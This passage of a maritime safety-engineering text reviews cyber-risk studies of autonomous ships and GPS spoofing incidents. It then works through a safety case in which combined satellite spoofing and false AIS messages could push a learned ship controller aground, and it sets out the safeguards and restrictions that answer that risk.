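Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues (2019), in *Safety related cyber-attacks identification and assessment for autonomous inland ships*, examined a 50-metre cargo barge that a European project planned to convert for crewless operation around the port of Antwerp. They mapped the control equipment and its connections, listed possible attackers and known vulnerabilities, and worked out what each attack could do to the barge. They scored each scenario for frequency and severity, proposed safeguards, and scored it again. They concentrated on terrorists with good technical knowledge of the barge because they considered this group the most interested in causing an accident.

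Of the 48 scenarios, 19 were initially critical, 24 tolerable and 5 negligible. With the safeguards, none was critical, 21 were tolerable and 27 were negligible. Four scenarios had initial scores of 9 or more, on a scale where 8 is already intolerable.

| Target and attack | Frequency + severity at first | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Control station on board: an intruder gets in | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
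| Control centre ashore: an attacker tricks staff into giving access | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Collision-avoidance system: malware | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Situational-awareness system: malware | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The improvement is less certain than it looks. Each step on the frequency scale is a factor of ten, so the fall from 6 to 2 means that a locked door, cameras, alarms and stronger login checks make a successful intrusion 10,000 times rarer. Because that figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, the company should not reuse the scores from Bolbot and colleagues, though it can reuse their scenarios. They suggest that several experts should repeat the ranking.

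The most relevant design change they propose is a separate system that checks whether the automatic navigation system's actions are safe. It is meant to counter malware in the collision-avoidance system, the only threat in their table whose severity falls as well as its frequency. They also recommend plausibility checks on satellite positions, antennas that resist interference, and a safe shutdown if the barge loses a critical system. They considered only one attack at a time and left combinations to a more detailed analysis.

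Tam and Jones, in *Cyber-Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships*, took more account of what attackers want. They rated the systems of three ships then at the planning stage by what an attack could cause, how easy it would be and how much the attacker would gain. The gain can depend on the voyage, since a terrorist might have little interest in an empty container ship but a strong interest in one loaded with fertiliser. Across all the ships and attackers, the systems most at risk were satellite navigation, networks of sensors, and the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. Some ratings are rough because Tam and Jones assumed the cyber defences of an ordinary ship where a project had published nothing about its own.

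iTrust (2023), a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, produced guidelines for ships that operators control from shore. Its researchers matched each component against catalogues of known attack techniques, which gave more than 5,000 separate risks. The navigation and situational-awareness system had 427 low, 32 medium and 2 high risks. A radar had 604 and a satellite receiver only 27, all of them low. Those counts probably depend heavily on how many catalogued techniques apply to each component, so they are poor evidence that the radar is the more dangerous one to attack.

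The guidelines describe an attack much like the one the company has to consider, in which someone feeds data about invented ships to a collision-avoidance algorithm to force the real ship onto a chosen track. The checklist includes comparing AIS with radar, carrying a backup such as inertial navigation, and setting strict fail-safes for when the data are suspect. A shipowner can't carry out some of the other items, such as encrypting satellite signals. Bolbot and Tam both advised on the guidelines, so these three sources are less independent than their broad agreement suggests.

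### Satellite interference at sea

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, while spoofing imitates them to give the receiver a false position. Both are common enough for a shipping company to plan for. *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), published by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, gives the main results of research at Georgia Tech.

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, on 10 May 2025, possibly because of spoofing. Before the grounding, its AIS data showed large jumps in position, including one to a point some 80 kilometres inland (Maritime Risk International, *Spoofing grounding*, 2025). The data company Windward considered spoofing the likely cause (Schuler, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, 2025). Another company, Pole Star Global, concluded that fake signals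 had given the crew a false position (Schuler, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, 2025). The salvage took more than five weeks (Down To Earth, *When GPS lies at sea*).

These are commercial analysts' conclusions, not the findings of an accident investigation. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that MSC had not publicly confirmed the cause, and The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* calls the ship a "possible" victim. The jumps are good evidence that something interfered with the position the ship was broadcasting. They don't show which position the officers were using to steer, or whether the ship would have grounded anyway. A safety case should cite spoofing only as the suspected cause of the grounding.

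A less serious incident off Long Beach, California, on 29 January 2026 has an official explanation. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how the AIS positions of at least seven ships jumped and one container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. Several ships were close together in the traffic lanes, but the night was clear and all of them reached port safely. The local harbour safety committee recorded "a GPS testing event as the likely cause" in its minutes.

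The Long Beach incident happened without an attacker, so the ship has to cope with interference even when nobody is targeting it. The incident also affected many ships at once. AIS normally broadcasts each ship's position from satellite navigation, so one source of interference can falsify both a ship's own position and its picture of the traffic. The company therefore can't treat errors in the two as independent failures.

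Software can easily reject a reported position that jumps 80 kilometres or a reported speed of 100 knots for a cargo ship. A careful attacker would shift the position slowly, by a distance small enough to look normal.

### Two small errors that add up

The hypothetical ship is 120 metres long and 20 metres wide. It enters port at 10 knots through a channel 300 metres wide, keeping to the right, with 65 metres of clear water between its hull and the channel's edge. The learned controller gets the ship's position from satellite navigation and the positions of other vessels from AIS and radar. It accepts an AIS report only if the radar shows something in the same place.

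The company has also fitted a position monitor, which compares the satellite position with one calculated from radar distances to fixed beacons. The monitor raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 25 metres. Because the radar position can be wrong by up to 10 metres, the satellite position could be wrong by up to 35 metres without an alarm.

An attacker in a small boat ahead of the ship transmits fake satellite signals that move its apparent position to the left by 0.2 metres a second. The controller steers right to compensate. After about three minutes, the ship is 35 metres closer to the edge of the channel, although its satellite position still shows it on the planned track.

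The attacker then broadcasts AIS messages that identify the small boat as a large ship on a collision course. The radar shows a real object there, so the cross-check passes, as a basic cross-check did in Walter and colleagues' sea trials. The controller turns right to avoid the supposed ship and uses 40 of the 65 metres that appear available.

| What the attacker falsifies | Clear water used | Clear water left |
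|---|---|---|
| Position only | 35 metres | 30 metres |
| Traffic only | 40 metres | 25 metres |
| Both | 75 metres | None: the ship is aground |

An engineer who analysed the attacks one at a time would find both tolerable. The position monitor never raises an alarm, because the second attack doesn't increase the difference between the two positions.

The company therefore adds a channel guard, a separate computer with conventional software, its own radar and a direct connection to the steering. It calculates the distance to the channel's edge from radar alone and takes over when that distance falls to 25 metres. Because of radar error, the true distance could then be only 15 metres. If the ship moves another 12 metres sideways before it straightens up, 3 metres remain. The company could set the guard to act sooner, but even at 25 metres it will sometimes interrupt the controller's manoeuvre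 to avoid a real ship, because that manoeuvre can use 40 metres and leave only 25.

### The record for this scenario

The company can record the scenario in eight entries.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The ship leaves the channel or turns into another ship's path |
| Attacker assumed | A small group with a boat, radio equipment and the ship's timetable, but no access to its computers or the control centre |
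| Path | Imitation satellite signals shift the ship's position; false AIS messages make a small boat look like a large ship |
| Effect on the controller | It works as trained, but on false data, and steers up to 75 metres too far to the right |
| Safeguards that survive | The channel guard; the harbour's own radar and voice radio |
| Fallback | A conventional autopilot follows the channel by radar, at 6 knots, to an anchorage 2 nautical miles ahead |
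| Remaining risk | The guard steers into real traffic; heavy rain hides the beacons from the radar; a better-equipped attacker also jams the radar |
| Who accepts it | A named company director, the flag state and the harbour master |

The argument covers only the attacker described in the record. A navy could also jam the ship's radar, and the company should state that the record doesn't cover this. Later in the record, the company assumes that the attack succeeds, as in a security PHA review, and lists only the safeguards that would still work. It leaves out the position monitor and the AIS cross-check because this attacker can deceive them.

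The company also claims no credit for the remote operator, whose ordinary display shows the same false position. Tam and Jones warn that staff ashore may be unable to tell which sensors are still reliable. iTrust adds that ships at this level of automation can't detect when they have reached the limits of their competence, so they depend on operators to notice. The company could claim some credit if it gave the operator a second display fed only by the guard's radar, then measured how quickly operators reacted to it.

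Three parties have to accept the remaining risk, because it doesn't fall on the company alone. A director can accept a risk to the company's own ship, but not on behalf of the crew of an oncoming tanker. The flag state also needs a standard to judge by. Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, points out that IMO's rules don't clearly define a framework for acceptable levels of safety, and that relying on national regulators can lead to different requirements in different countries. The record should therefore include the criterion the flag state applied, so that another country's authority can see what the approval meant.

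### Why the ship doesn't simply stop

The safe shutdown that Bolbot and colleagues recommend for the barge might work in a quiet canal, but stopping in this channel could cause the accident that the guard is meant to prevent.

A rudder steers a ship by deflecting the water flowing past it, so the ship loses its steering as it slows down. If the ship stops with 30 metres of clear water beside it, a cross-current of 1 knot will carry it to the edge of the channel in about a minute. A ship following one nautical mile behind at 10 knots will reach the same place in six minutes. If that second ship needs 900 metres to stop, its crew has about three minutes to notice the problem and react.

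Anchoring is also dangerous. With 100 metres of chain out, the stern of a 120-metre ship could swing up to about 220 metres from the anchor, which would block most of the channel. An attacker could then close the port with a cheap jammer, without deceiving the controller.

At 6 knots the ship can still steer, and it reaches the anchorage in 20 minutes. The company has to show that the radar, autopilot and guard can get it there without satellite signals, including in heavy rain. In open water, with no other ship nearby, stopping may well be the better choice. The company therefore needs to choose and assess a fallback for each stretch of the route, which fits the MASS Code's approach to fallback states.

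### The fragment of the safety case

The top claim is that an attacker of the kind described cannot use false satellite and AIS signals to make the ship run aground or collide in the approach channel. It rests on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Reopened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False satellite and AIS signals do not affect the guard | Wiring drawings; a test that feeds false signals to every receiver on board | The guard's compass takes a correction from the satellite receiver | Any new sensor, cable or software in the guard |
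| 2. The guard keeps the ship in the channel whatever the controller commands | Sea trials that measure sideways movement after the guard takes over | A fully loaded ship in a strong current moves more than 12 metres | A change to the channel, steering gear or maximum load |
| 3. The ship can reach the anchorage without satellites, AIS or the controller | Full-length drills by day, by night and in rain | Heavy rain hides the beacons from the radar | A failed drill; a moved or damaged beacon |
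| 4. This attacker cannot alter the guard | Attack tests; updates only by cable, on board, with a physical key | One maintenance laptop updates both the guard and the controller | A new remote connection or maintenance contractor |
| 5. The ship does not hit real traffic when the guard takes over | Not yet sufficient | Six collisions in 400 simulated takeovers | New test results; any change to the controller, guard or traffic rules |

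The first defeater is easy to miss because many ships' compasses use speed and latitude from a satellite receiver to correct small errors. A guard with its own radar could therefore still depend on satellites through its compass. The drawings may not make this dependence obvious, but the test would reveal it, because the guard's calculated position would move when the engineers changed the false signals. The company could answer the defeater by disconnecting the correction and allowing for a slightly larger heading error.

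None of the first four claims depends on the learned controller behaving well, so the company can retrain it without reassessing them. Retraining could affect the fifth claim, because a retrained controller might steer close to the channel's edge more often, and each time the guard takes over, the ship could collide with something.

### Recording a claim that the company cannot support

In the simulated tests for the fifth claim, the guard took control 400 times while a real ship was approaching. It kept the cargo ship in the channel every time, but in six runs it steered into the approaching ship. The claim is therefore false as written. The company could adjust the guard and repeat the tests, but even after 400 new runs without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.7 per cent per takeover, at 95 per cent confidence.

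A promise of further tests isn't evidence either. Until the company has evidence, it has to restrict the operation or add a safeguard. If it does neither, the flag state should refuse approval.

The simplest restriction is one-way traffic. If the harbour master keeps oncoming ships out of the channel while the autonomous ship is in it, the company can make the narrower claim that the ship will not hit an oncoming ship because none will be there. The evidence would be the port's written rule and its traffic log. Fishing boats and yachts may ignore the rule, so the risk to them still needs its own entry. The port also loses capacity, since a 5-nautical-mile channel would be closed to oncoming ships for half an hour each time the autonomous ship used it.

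The extra safeguard could be a crewed tug attached to the ship's stern. The tug's crew can see traffic directly, and the tug can slow or turn the ship regardless of what the ship's computers do. The company would have to test this with a loaded ship, and the cost of the tug might cancel out the savings from sailing without a crew.

If the port rejects one-way traffic and no suitable tug is available, the flag state should refuse approval for the channel. It could still approve the open-sea part of the voyage, with a crew boarding before the ship reaches the channel. For this example, suppose that the port agrees to one-way traffic. The entry in the safety case might read:

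- Claim: the ship does not hit real traffic when the guard takes over.
- Status: not supported. Six collisions in 400 simulated takeovers, all with oncoming ships.
- Restriction: the ship enters the channel only when the harbour master confirms one-way traffic by voice radio.
- Still open: collisions with small craft that ignore the rule.
- Accepted by: the director, the flag state and the harbour master, each by name.
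- Expires: after six months. Without new evidence and a new decision, the ship stops using the channel.

The last line prevents a temporary restriction from becoming permanent simply because nobody reviewed it. The harbour master confirms by voice because this attacker can falsify AIS. Someone could imitate a voice too, so the operator should call the harbour back on a known number.

### The same ship under two other approaches

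If the company relied only on its safety management system, the top claim would be that the company identifies and controls cyber risks to navigation. The evidence would be a procedure for handling satellite interference, operators' training records and reports of past incidents. The drills under the third claim would fit almost unchanged, but the sea trials and simulated takeovers would have no obvious place. Every document could pass an audit without anyone noticing that 35 metres and 40 metres add up to more than 65 metres.

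A company that chose to assure the learned controller itself would replace the second claim, perhaps with the claim that the controller keeps the ship in the channel when its satellite position is up to 35 metres wrong and any AIS message may be false. The position monitor enforces the 35-metre limit, so engineers could train the controller never to use more than 25 of the 65 metres, which would leave 5 metres spare in the worst case. The evidence would be a long search, like the one for the shuttle bus, for false positions and traffic that make the ship use more than 30 metres. Engineers would have to show again that the claim holds each time they retrained the controller.

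This would protect against grounding less well than the guard, because the search could miss something. But a controller that stayed further from the edge would trigger the guard less often, so there would be fewer occasions when the guard could steer the ship into real traffic. A company that kept the guard could therefore use the same tests to support the fifth claim, where its evidence is weakest.
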